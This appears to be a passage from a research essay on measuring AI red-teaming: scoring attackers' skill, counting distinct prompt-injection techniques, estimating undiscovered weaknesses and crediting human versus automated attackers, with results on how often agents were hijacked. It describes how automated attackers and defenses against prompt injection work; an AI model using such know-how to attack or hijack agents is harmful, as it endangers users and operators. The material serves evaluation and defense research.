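A single score may combine several skills. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each of three settings (agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen), and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Someone who is excellent at attacking coding agents may therefore be only average in the other settings. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace the single score with 18 scales. They rate how much of each ability a task demands and compare this with what an AI system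 can do, which lets them predict that a system will fail and identify the missing ability that explains the failure. For red-teamers, the scales might be programming, languages, persuasion and subject knowledge, but a few hundred attempts per person would be enough to estimate two or three scales at most.

Zhou and colleagues also object that item response estimates depend strongly on who took the test. A skill of zero means average for that group, so the same person would get a lower estimate in a contest full of professionals. Comparing estimates from two contests requires people or targets that appeared in both.

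A single rating can still be useful despite these failures. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and votes between chatbots. The model fit none of them, and players' skills changed over time. Yet in six of the eight, simple chess-style ratings predicted the next result better than more complicated systems did, because, according to Tang and colleagues, each player had too few games for the complicated systems to learn from. Red-teaming records are usually thin too, so a wrong but simple model may well be the best available. Tang and colleagues also warn that such ratings can put players in the wrong order when matches are arranged badly, as they are in a contest where people choose their own targets.

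### What researchers have fitted to people

No published study seems to have fitted an item response model to individual human red-teamers. The applications above concern AI agents, graders, riders or people answering questions.

The closest analysis is Ganguli and colleagues' study of their 324 crowdworkers. They used a linear mixed model to predict the result of each attack from the AI model under attack, how harmful the attacker's stated plan was, the website that had recruited the attacker, and a separate term for each person. The personal terms shrink toward the average much as the estimates for A and B did. But they fitted the mixed model mainly to check that their comparison of AI models held up after allowing for who had attacked which one, and it did.

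Unlike a Rasch model, this model predicts a score instead of a chance of success. It also has no difficulty parameter for individual scenarios, since the workers chose their own topics. One of the two scores was the worker's own rating of the attack, so a generous self-rater could look like a skilled attacker. When Ganguli and colleagues had other people rate the attacks, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.55 once they left out the attacker's own rating.

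The data for a proper attempt exist. Ganguli and colleagues released their data with an anonymous number for each worker, and the random assignment of workers to 12 versions of the AI assistant should provide plenty of links. For more recent attackers, Gray Swan has the records of its contests, and it shared the full data from the prompt injection contest with the UK and US government institutes that test AI.

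Estimates of one red-teamer's skill are likely to be noisy. Feffer and colleagues fitted a related model to attacks from a single automated attacker, so skill did not vary. The target, the type of harm and the instructions together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success. Most of the rest came from differences between individual attacks and from chance.

### A fixed set of scenarios and a retest

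A developer could avoid many of these problems by designing a test instead of analyzing a contest afterward. It would give each person a random selection from a fixed set of scenarios, plus a few that everyone gets. Random assignment prevents people from picking easy targets, and the shared scenarios help put everyone's scores on a common scale. Each person would see the scenarios in random order, which spreads the effects of practice evenly across them. Everyone would have the same number of attempts and the same time on each scenario, to control for hours spent. They would also follow the same stopping rule, either using all their attempts or stopping at the first success. Most scenarios should be ones that an average participant can break reasonably often, with a few very hard ones to distinguish among the best.

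The developer would then check the recorded successes, rerun them, and fit the model with a term for attempts that share an idea. The developer could quickly test the result by splitting the scenarios randomly into two halves and comparing the skill estimates from each. Cong and colleagues did this for their graders and got a correlation above 0.99 between the halves, but each grader had marked a very large number of answers. Their estimates of answer difficulty, which used only 8 or 9 graders at a time, had a correlation of about 0.79. The correlation for red-teamers with a hundred attempts each would probably be lower than either.

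A stronger test is to invite the same people back some weeks later with new scenarios. The scenarios need to be new because participants may remember what worked and the developer may have fixed it. If the first ranking was mostly luck, the people at the top will fall back toward the average. How far they fall depends on the targets. By the approximation used for A and B, about 89% of the variation in scores among typical attackers would reflect skill after 100 attempts on the 8.5% target, but only about a third would on the 0.5% target. On the 0.5% target, someone who scored 1.5 units above average the first time would be expected to score about 0.5 above average the second time, even if their skill hasn't changed.

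Assigned scenarios don't test whether a red-teamer knows where to look, which is an ability developers want. Someone who does poorly on the fixed test may still notice a harm that nobody had written a scenario for. The developer could add a round in which people choose their own goals, but should score it by how many new weaknesses each person finds, not by success rate.

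## Counting distinct weaknesses and estimating those not yet found

To score red-teamers by the new weaknesses they find, a developer has to tell a new weakness from another instance of an old one. A count of successful attacks doesn't separate the two. In the Gray Swan contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but this could have happened even if everyone had spent the second week repeating techniques from the first. The developer also needs to estimate how many weaknesses remain, to decide whether another month of attacks is worth paying for.

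### When a larger collection trains a weaker model

Zorz's report that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack refers to an experiment in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two published automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack new to both copies. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

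Those percentages correspond to 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks. Two equally robust models would differ by that much by chance in roughly one test out of ten. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and PISmith's collection gave the weaker result in three of the four settings. But apart from the first gap of eight tasks, the gaps were only one or two tasks, and the two collections were nearly the same size on the second model. The researchers also made the test hard by choosing tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

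According to He and colleagues, this happens because an attacker rewarded for success finds a trick that works and reuses it on task after task. Both attackers also have incentives for variety, but these are based on differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on these attacks may learn to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks and stay vulnerable to others.

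To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked and condensed the descriptions into a small set of basic strategies. Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. If an attacker kept discovering useful strategies, its rating should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating leveled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after early training. This fits the explanation, but the researchers haven't checked the ratings against human judgments and don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

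Their own attacker earns extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that its earlier ones don't explain. It produced the largest collection, 8,299 attacks, and when a model was trained on them with the same method, attacks against it succeeded on only 20% of the 40 tasks. So a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The attackers also differed in how they sampled tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites cleaner evidence from research on jailbreaks, in which covering more techniques improved robustness even when the number of training attacks stayed the same.

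### How the grouping changes the count

The simplest way to group attacks is by wording. This catches near-copies, such as the 63 attacks by one contestant, but misses the same trick when it is reworded. Embeddings, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, do better with paraphrases. But subject matter also affects the numbers, so two attacks that mention the same bank account may look alike even if they use different tricks.

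A developer can also write a taxonomy of techniques and have people or a language model sort the attacks into it. This comes closest to what the developer wants to know, but somebody has to decide how fine the categories should be. Damianakis and Psounis show how much this matters. They used a taxonomy with three levels to compare their automated attacker, AUTOPI, with others on the same target:

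| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes, out of 6 | Techniques, out of 34 | Sub-techniques, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI | 43% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 65% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 87% | 6 | 21 | 38 |

The three attackers found the same number of distinct weaknesses when these are grouped into the broadest categories. Under the finest classification, AUTOPI found about twice as many sub-techniques as Climbing the Hill, although Climbing the Hill broke twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI.

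AUTOPI has a built-in advantage, because it writes attacks for each sub-technique in the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it. To check this, they first compared 98 successes from each attacker. The technique counts were closer, at 22.9 for AUTOPI, 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. They then compared embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AUTOPI's according to one embedding model and more varied according to another. When the researchers removed the scenarios that a stock attack already breaks, AUTOPI's attacks were more varied according to both models. The choice of grouping can therefore change which attacker looks more varied.

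Counts of published attacks also depend on what is counted. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) counts 2,521 groups of attacks, which occupy 401 categories in its taxonomy. It acknowledges that its main categories are design choices and that others would give different results. *ASPIRE* (2026), which introduces another automated attacker, counts combinations of the harm, the method and the place where the attacker planted the text, so one method that causes two kinds of harm counts twice. Damianakis and Psounis report that, by this count, a search that only refined what already worked found 24 vulnerabilities and one that only explored found 81, although the first succeeded slightly more often (45.5% against 40.0%).

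None of these groupings is a direct count of weaknesses, because two techniques may exploit the same one. A developer could test for this by training a copy of the model on attacks from one group and then rerunning the other groups. If the attacks in another group also stop working, the two groups probably exploit the same weakness. This test is expensive, so most developers will have to count techniques and treat the total as an approximation of the number of weaknesses.

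### Success rises while variety falls

Training can also make an attacker's attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce an effect that Bullwinkel et al. had reported earlier that year. Two small open models, an attacker and a defender, trained against each other for 12 rounds, and Tava ran the experiment three times. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. After each of its 24 updates, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request.

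By the end, that distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs. The share of requests that the attacker broke with its first attack rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Tava measured this share against the original, untrained defender, so the increase is due to the attacker.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 41% and 66% above its starting level before falling, so a shorter experiment might have found the opposite effect. The attacks also got longer, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%. Tava decided to end the experiment partway through, after seeing a clear drop, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. No run used a fixed defender, so the study can't show whether training the two models together caused the drop. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders to avoid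 a similar loss of variety.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families. A plain count of families would hide most of the change, because a family with one success counts as much as a family with a thousand. Ecologists have the same problem with a forest that contains 20 species of tree but consists almost entirely of oaks. They use the effective number of species, which for techniques with shares *p* of the successes is

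$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The sum inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is the entropy. If five techniques are equally common, *D* is 5, and if one of them dominates, *D* is close to 1. *ASPIRE* divides the same entropy by its maximum, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

In Tava's data, the family that ended up largest grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late, and the effective number of families fell from 3.8 to 3.0. That number was only 2.2 before training, so by this measure the attacker ended up more varied than it began, while the embeddings show a large loss of variety. The results differ partly because the untrained attacker had only 20 successes, too few to reveal its rarer families. Also, the embeddings compare attacks on the same request, while the family shares are calculated from successes pooled across requests and runs, and a broad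 family can contain a lot of repetition.

A count of distinct strategies can also overstate how varied an attacker is. *Agent Against Agent* reports that PIMiner discovered seven strategies, but two of them supply about 80% of the examples it stored for later use, so its effective number of strategies is a little under four.

### Estimating what is missing

The effective number describes only the techniques that attackers have already found. Ecologists estimate how many species are missing from a sample by looking at the rarest ones in it, and the same approach can estimate how many techniques attackers have missed. Suppose a team has 100 successful attacks that use 20 techniques. Eight of the techniques appear once, four appear twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 84 successes.

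The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new technique is the number of techniques seen once, *f*₁, divided by the number of successes, *n*:

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{8}{100} = 8\%.$$

We can see why by shuffling the 100 successes and looking at the last one. There is an 8 in 100 chance that its technique is one of the eight that appear only once, and so is absent from the other 99. With only 100 successes, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about four percentage points.

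The Chao1 estimate of the total number of techniques also uses the number seen twice, *f*₂. With *S* for the number of techniques found so far, it is

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 20 + \frac{8^2}{2\times 4} = 28.$$

When many techniques appear once and few appear twice, many rare ones are probably still undiscovered. If 12 techniques had appeared twice instead of four, the estimate would be about 23. Statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound because any number of techniques could be so rare that a sample of 100 successes provides no evidence of them. The team in the example should therefore expect at least eight more.

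*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates to automated software testing and gives a formula for how much more testing is needed to reach a given level of discovery. By that formula, the team would need about 98 more successes to reach 25 of the 28 techniques. That would take about 3,100 attempts at the contest's average success rate of 3.2% per attempt, or about 20,000 at the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5.

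The estimates depend heavily on how the team groups its attacks. If an analyst treats two of the techniques seen once as the same technique, the estimated total falls from 28 to about 23. If the analyst instead splits one of the techniques seen twice into two, the total rises to about 38. Two analysts could easily disagree about one pair of attacks, so the team should choose its categories before it sees the counts and report the estimate at more than one level of detail.

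The 8% also applies only to the attackers who produced the data. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes this point about ordinary software. The fraction of defects seen once estimates how many future users will run into an unknown defect if the data are reports from a sample of users, but if a testing program generated the data, it describes only what that program is likely to hit. A low figure from an automated attacker is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal with different habits would find.

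### People and machines as two samples

A developer that uses both human red-teamers and automated attacks can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many weaknesses neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read the same code.

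Suppose people find 30 weaknesses, machines find 40, and 12 of these are the same. The machines have found 12 of the people's 30, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is 40 divided by 0.4, or 100. In general, if the two groups find *n*₁ and *n*₂ weaknesses and *m* of them are the same, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30\times 40}{12} = 100.$$

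Together they have found 58 (30 + 40 − 12) of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of 97 instead of 100, with a 95% range from about 65 to 130.

This assumes that the machines are as likely to find a weakness that people found as one that people missed. In the table below, the system has 100 weaknesses, people find 30 and machines find 40, and only the overlap changes.

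| How people and machines search | Found by both | Found in total | Estimated total | Share apparently found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 58 | 100 | 58% |
| Both mostly find the same easy weaknesses | 21 | 49 | 57 | 86% |
| Each mostly searches a different area | 4 | 66 | 300 | 22% |

In the second row, 40 of the weaknesses are easy to find. People find 24 of these and machines find 34, but each finds only six of the 60 hard ones. The developer would think it had found 86% of the weaknesses when it had found 49%. In the third row, the weaknesses fall into two areas of 50. People find 27 in the first area and three in the second, while machines find four in the first and 36 in the second. The small overlap between what people and machines find makes it look as though hundreds of weaknesses remain.

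*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar overestimate in an earlier study of links between documents. One program looked for citations by label and another for citations by name. Because authors normally use one or the other, the two programs found few of the same links, which pushed the estimate up.

Both errors are likely with human and automated red-teamers. Both groups tend to find the obvious weaknesses, which lowers the estimate. But people may notice subtle harms while machines work through prewritten scenarios, which raises it. The two errors could cancel out, and a developer couldn't tell from the counts alone whether they had. The developer can reduce the problem by giving people and machines the same scenarios and making a separate estimate for each area. The estimate still leaves out weaknesses that neither group could find, such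 as one that appears only in a language nobody tried.

The developer also has to decide which findings match. If three of the 12 matches are mistaken, the estimate rises from 100 to 133, and if the developer has missed three real matches, it falls to 80. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested how matching errors affect estimates of how many actions an AI agent had taken, using several logs that each recorded only some of them. When records had exact identification numbers, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro matched records by what the actions did, this fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in another. Red-team findings have no identification numbers, so the developer has to match them by what the attacks did.

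Theodoro also found that the output gives no sign of when the estimate is wrong. In one test, the logs became 20% more likely to lose the actions that one of the other records couldn't show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before.

In a live experiment where two of the logs tended to fail together, Theodoro added a different kind of record, which showed what the agent had changed. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs, compared with 10 without that record. For red-teaming, the equivalent might be reports from ordinary users, who probably miss different weaknesses than experts and machines do. A third source also lets a statistical model allow for overlap between each pair of sources, though the model still needs an assumption about all three together that the data can't test.

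### Why attackers are harder to sample than species

Böhme developed his approach for fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of partly random inputs to software. Each input counts as an animal, and the path it takes through the code counts as its species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried about 64 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had come up once and 70 twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. By the end of the week, after 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

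So the supposed lower bound was about 18% higher at 12 hours than at the end of the week, probably because the fuzzer learns. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it. A few hours before the 12-hour mark, it had reached a new part of the program, and many of the paths there had probably come up only once. The estimators assume that the chance of finding each species stays about the same throughout, and Böhme expects the error to shrink only as discoveries become rare.

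Red-teamers adapt much more than fuzzers do, and their habits can push the estimates either way. Suppose the attackers in the earlier example stop exploring and repeat their best trick until they have 1,000 successes. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 8% to 0.8%, although they have learned nothing new about the system. An attacker that avoids repeating itself pushes the estimates up. If it finds 20 techniques and uses each once, the estimated chance that the next success is new is 100%, and the version of Chao1 for samples with no repeats estimates 210 techniques in total. For this reason, Böhme says his framework doesn't apply to testing tools that deliberately take a different path every time. The same objection applies, at least in part, to He and colleagues' attacker, which earns rewards for novelty, and to AUTOPI, which works through a list.

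The target can change too. *Active Attacks* (2025) retrains the target after every round so that old attacks stop working and the attacker has to look for different ones. Developers do something similar when they fix weaknesses during a campaign. A technique that appears only once may then be rare, or it may be common but blocked by a fix after its first success. Fixes can also create new weaknesses. To use these estimates, a developer should keep the target unchanged while collecting data and start a new count for each new version.

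A developer can partly correct for attackers who repeat themselves by treating each attacker as one sample and using Böhme's version of the estimators for samples that can each contain several species. The number of techniques that only one attacker found then replaces the number seen once, so a person who uses a favorite trick 63 times counts only once for it. If eight of 20 techniques have one finder and four have two, Chao1 again gives 28. This method still assumes that attackers work separately, so if they swapped tips during a contest, the search would look more complete than it is.

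For an automated attacker, the natural sample is a separate training run. Tava's three runs succeeded in quite different ways. In one, a single family accounted for 79% of successes, while in another, most successes were spread over four families. Together the runs generated 110,592 attacks during training, but on this basis they would count as three samples.

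## Estimating what one more attacker adds

Once a developer has grouped successful attacks by the weakness they exploit, it can work out which weaknesses it would have missed without a particular attacker. Suppose an automated attacker finds weaknesses *a* to *f*, an expert finds *a* to *d*, and a novice finds only *g*. For now, all seven count as equally severe.

### Solo, leave-one-out and Shapley values

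As before, v(S) is the total severity of the distinct weaknesses that a group S finds. Let N be the whole group of *n* attackers, machines included. Attacker *i*'s solo value is what they find alone, and their leave-one-out value is what the developer would lose by removing only them:

$$\text{solo}_i = v(\{i\}), \qquad \text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The Shapley value averages what attacker *i* adds over all joining orders. Across those orders, *i* joins equally often after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* − 1 of the others, so

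$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \text{gain}_i(j),$$

where gain(*j*) is the amount that *i* adds to a group of *j* other attackers, averaged over all groups of that size. Three attackers can join in six orders. In three of them the expert comes before the automated attacker and adds four weaknesses, and in the other three the expert comes after it and adds none, for an average of two. The automated attacker adds six when it comes before the expert and two when it comes after, for an average of four. The novice always adds one.

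| Attacker | Finds | Solo | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | *a* to *f* | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert | *a* to *d* | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Novice | *g* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 11 | 3 | 7 |

The expert has a higher solo value and Shapley value than the novice but a lower leave-one-out value, because the automated attacker found everything the expert did.

Machine learning researchers use the same measures to value training data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) treats leave-one-out and Shapley values as part of one family of measures that average a contribution over groups of different sizes. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest group, while the Shapley value weights every size equally. Solo value fits the same formula, with all the weight on the empty group.

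The three numbers differ because of diminishing returns. If S is part of a larger group T, then T has found everything S has, so anything new to T is also new to S:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\ge\; v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T).$$

An attacker therefore adds the most when alone and the least when joining last, and the Shapley value lies in between. The novice's value is 1 by all three measures because nobody else finds *g*.

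How fast returns diminish depends on how much the findings overlap. Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, took answers that British teenagers had given to an intelligence test, combined them by majority vote and scored the result as if one person had taken the test. The combined score rose quickly with the size of the group but leveled off at about 115 with 14 people, compared with an individual average of about 100. Higher scorers generally had higher Shapley values, but among people who scored 105, the values ranged from very high to negative, depending partly on whether their correct answers were ones that others had missed. (Negative values are possible there because a wrong vote can defeat a right one. One red-teamer's findings can't cancel another's.)

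Recent evidence from software security is mixed. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security vendor Echo ran three AI models on the same open-source code and found 121 distinct potential flaws. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. On average, each model found about 48 flaws, 33 of which the others missed, so removing a model would lose about 70% of what it had found. Some of this may be luck, since two runs of the same model can also find different flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the opposite problem at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where several people run the same tools and submit duplicates. A new red-teamer who mainly runs the developer's own automated attacker may therefore add very little, whereas a second automated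 attacker with a different design might add a lot.

### Whom to keep and how to share credit

Leave-one-out value suits a decision about whether to keep someone, because it compares the developer's two options, keeping that person or letting them go. In the example, the developer should prioritize keeping the novice over the expert if future searches turn out like this one.

A leave-one-out value is valid only when one attacker is removed at a time. Once the expert has gone, the automated attacker's value rises from 2 to 6. If two experts find the same ten weaknesses and nobody else does, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, but a developer that dismisses both will miss all ten.

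Leave-one-out shares credit poorly because, in the example, it gives out credit for only three of the seven weaknesses and none for *a* to *d*, while the Shapley value gives out credit for all seven. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argue for the Shapley value from three conditions: someone who never adds anything gets nothing, two people who always add the same amount get the same credit, and a person's values under separate scores add up to their value under the combined score. They say that leave-one-out fails these conditions, but it meets all three. The Shapley value differs by also meeting a fourth condition, that the shares sum to the group's total. *Incentive-Based Software Security* (2023) relies on this property when it proposes paying programmers their Shapley shares of a team's security gains.

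When value is a sum over separate weaknesses, there is no need to go through the orders. Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, proves that the Shapley value then splits each item equally among those who hold it. If *k*(*w*) attackers found weakness *w*, which has severity *s*(*w*), then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{w\in W(i)} \frac{s(w)}{k(w)}.$$

The expert and the automated attacker split the credit for *a* to *d* equally, so each gets 2. The automated attacker also gets full credit for *e* and *f*, which brings its total to 4. Dubey posed the general problem to students, fashion designers, actors and politicians who knew no game theory, and reports that they all suggested the equal split.

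Ginsburgh and Zang (2003), in *The Museum Pass Game and its Value*, reached the same rule for cities that sell one pass to many museums. The rule splits the income from each visitor equally among the museums they visited. However, Ginsburgh and Zang credit a group of museums only with visitors who went nowhere else. The equivalent in red-teaming is to credit a group of attackers only with the weaknesses that no one else found. So the shares are the same whether we count all the weaknesses each group finds or only those that would go unfound without it.

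### How severity moves the ranking

Suppose *g* has a severity of 5 and the other weaknesses stay at 1.

| Attacker | Solo | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Novice | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The novice goes from last to first on Shapley value, and now also leads on leave-one-out value. If *a* is the severe weakness instead, the expert's Shapley value doubles to 4. Their leave-one-out value is zero under any choice of weights, because the expert found nothing that the automated attacker missed.

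The ranking can therefore depend on one person's judgment of one weakness. By Shapley value, the novice ranks last if the severity of *g* is below 2, second if between 2 and 4, and first if above 4. Diehl and Wilson show that small, defensible changes to the definition of value can shift the results a lot, and that someone acting in bad faith can search the defensible definitions for one that favors a chosen group. A developer can limit this by scoring severity before it knows who found each weakness, and by checking whether the ranking holds under other reasonable scores.

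### Sampling orders, and luck

The equal split works only if value is a sum over separate weaknesses. But a developer may care most about how robust a model becomes after training on everyone's attacks. Two people's attacks could then be worth more together than separately, or one person's could do harm, as PISmith's large collection may have done. Ghorbani and Zou similarly found that, in medical data from 22 British health centers, one center's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer.

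In such cases, the developer has to estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders, because twenty attackers can join in about 2.4 quintillion orders. For each sampled order, it adds the attackers one at a time and records how much the value rises with each, then averages each attacker's results over the orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that each order provides a measurement for every attacker, that the estimates are right on average, and that their error falls with the square root of the number of orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. If every step requires training a model, 100 orders of 20 attackers mean about 2,000 training runs. Ghorbani and Zou save time by abandoning an order once the remaining members can add almost nothing.

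The number of orders needed depends on *r*, the gap between the most and the least that an attacker can add. According to *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022), the error stays within ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of orders *m* satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The expert in the example adds between 0 and 4, so 119 orders are enough to estimate their value to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. If *a* had a severity of 37, the expert would add between 0 and 40, and the formula would give about 11,800 orders.

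More computing can shrink this error, but it can't remove the luck in the search. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) distinguishes these two sources of uncertainty, using the example of a hospital that sells access to random batches of 500 patient records. Each batch has its own Shapley value, so a buyer needs several batches to estimate the average and the spread. Similarly, estimating the average and spread of a red-teamer's value takes several campaigns.

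Luck affects the estimate much more when finds are rare. For example, two attackers might each add an average value of 2 per campaign by finding weaknesses that nobody else finds. The first has a 50% chance of finding each of four weaknesses with severity 1. The second has a 5% chance of finding one weakness with severity 40, and so finds nothing in 19 campaigns out of 20 on average. The variance of the first attacker's value is 1 and that of the second is 76, so the developer would need 76 campaigns to estimate the second's average as precisely as it can estimate the first's from one.

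The expert's leave-one-out value of zero also comes from a single campaign. If the automated attacker finds each of *a* to *d* only 80% of the time, an expert who always finds them adds 0.8 weaknesses per campaign on average.

### Human and automated attacks in one pool

The same subtraction works for whole groups of attackers, such as all the humans or all the automated attackers. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) pooled human and automated attacks to test a defense against prompt injection. The defense turns untrusted text, such as an email, into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in a picture. Each scenario combined a legitimate banking task with a harmful goal.

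Zhang and colleagues had seven experts spend 144 hours attacking four models. The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, 386 of which worked on at least one model, with or without the defense. The researchers also used two automated attackers, one that learned to write short endings for existing attacks and one that wrote and revised whole attacks. They then reran the attacks found by people and machines against every model, and counted a scenario as broken if any attack worked. This avoids judging people by their average, which *The Attacker Moves Second* warns can mislead because many contest entries come from beginners or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

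The published percentages imply these counts, out of 42 scenarios:

| Target | Defense | Broken by human attacks | Broken by the whole pool | Added by machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 6 | 6 | 0 |
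| Claude Opus 4.7 | On | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column gives the leave-one-out value of the automated attackers as a group. They added a lot on GPT-5.4 mini and almost nothing on Claude Haiku 4.5, although they had developed attacks against both. The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are weaker evidence that automated attackers add little. Zhang and colleagues didn't aim the automated attackers at those two models, so all the automated attacks on them had been developed against other models, whereas people could work on them directly.

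A developer deciding whether to keep its human red-teamers would want the opposite figure, the number of scenarios that only people broke. Zhang and colleagues don't report it, and it can't be calculated from the numbers they do report. On GPT-5.4 mini without the defense, the machines must have broken the 15 scenarios that people missed, but they could have broken anywhere from none to all of the 20 that people broke, so the number that only people broke is between 0 and 20. Rerunning just the machines' attacks on the same 42 scenarios would give the exact number, and Zhang and colleagues plan to release their data.

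They also warn against comparing their human-only and pooled percentages directly. People attacked only 42 of the 45 banking scenarios, and the pooled results include the other three as scenarios with no human success. This would make people look slightly less useful than they were. But for the four models in the table, the pooled percentages fit 42 scenarios, not the stated 45. For instance, the 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 is 6 out of 42, and no whole number out of 45 gives that figure. The counts in the table are therefore based on the assumption that both sets of results cover the same 42 scenarios.

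### What these measures miss

All of these measures treat an attacker's findings as a fixed list that belongs to that attacker alone. Suppose the expert teaches the novice, who then finds *a* to *d* as well as *g* and a new weakness, *h*. The group's total rises from 7 to 8, but three attackers now share the credit for *a* to *d*, so the expert's Shapley value falls from 2 to 1.33. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (2019) identifies a similar problem in crowdsourcing, where plain Shapley shares give workers poor incentives to bring in others. It proposes crediting recruits only with what they add to the work of those who joined before them. If we treat the novice as the expert's recruit, the expert keeps 2 but still gets nothing for *h*.

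People can also give automated attackers starting points. Suppose the automated attacker found *e* and *f* only by building on the expert's attacks. Comparing the finished lists still gives the expert a leave-one-out value of 0. If the developer reruns the automated attacker without the expert's material, it finds only *a* to *d*, and the expert's leave-one-out value becomes 2 and their Shapley value 3. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses this approach for a team of language models, removing each model from every role it plays, including its contributions to a shared memory. The smallest model had a relatively high Shapley value on coding tasks even though the system rarely chose it to do the final work, because it also helped judge plans and fill the memory.

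Leave-one-out value also ignores timing. It assumes that a weakness nobody else found would have stayed unknown, but often someone would have found it later. If the automated attacker would have reached *g* after another three weeks, the novice gave the developer a three-week head start on fixing it. The expert may have given the developer a similar head start on *a* to *d* and still have a leave-one-out value of zero. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher at finding software flaws, and that both maintainers and attackers can run them. If this also holds for attacks on AI systems, most weaknesses would soon have been found anyway. But a short head start may still be worth paying for when criminals have the same tools.

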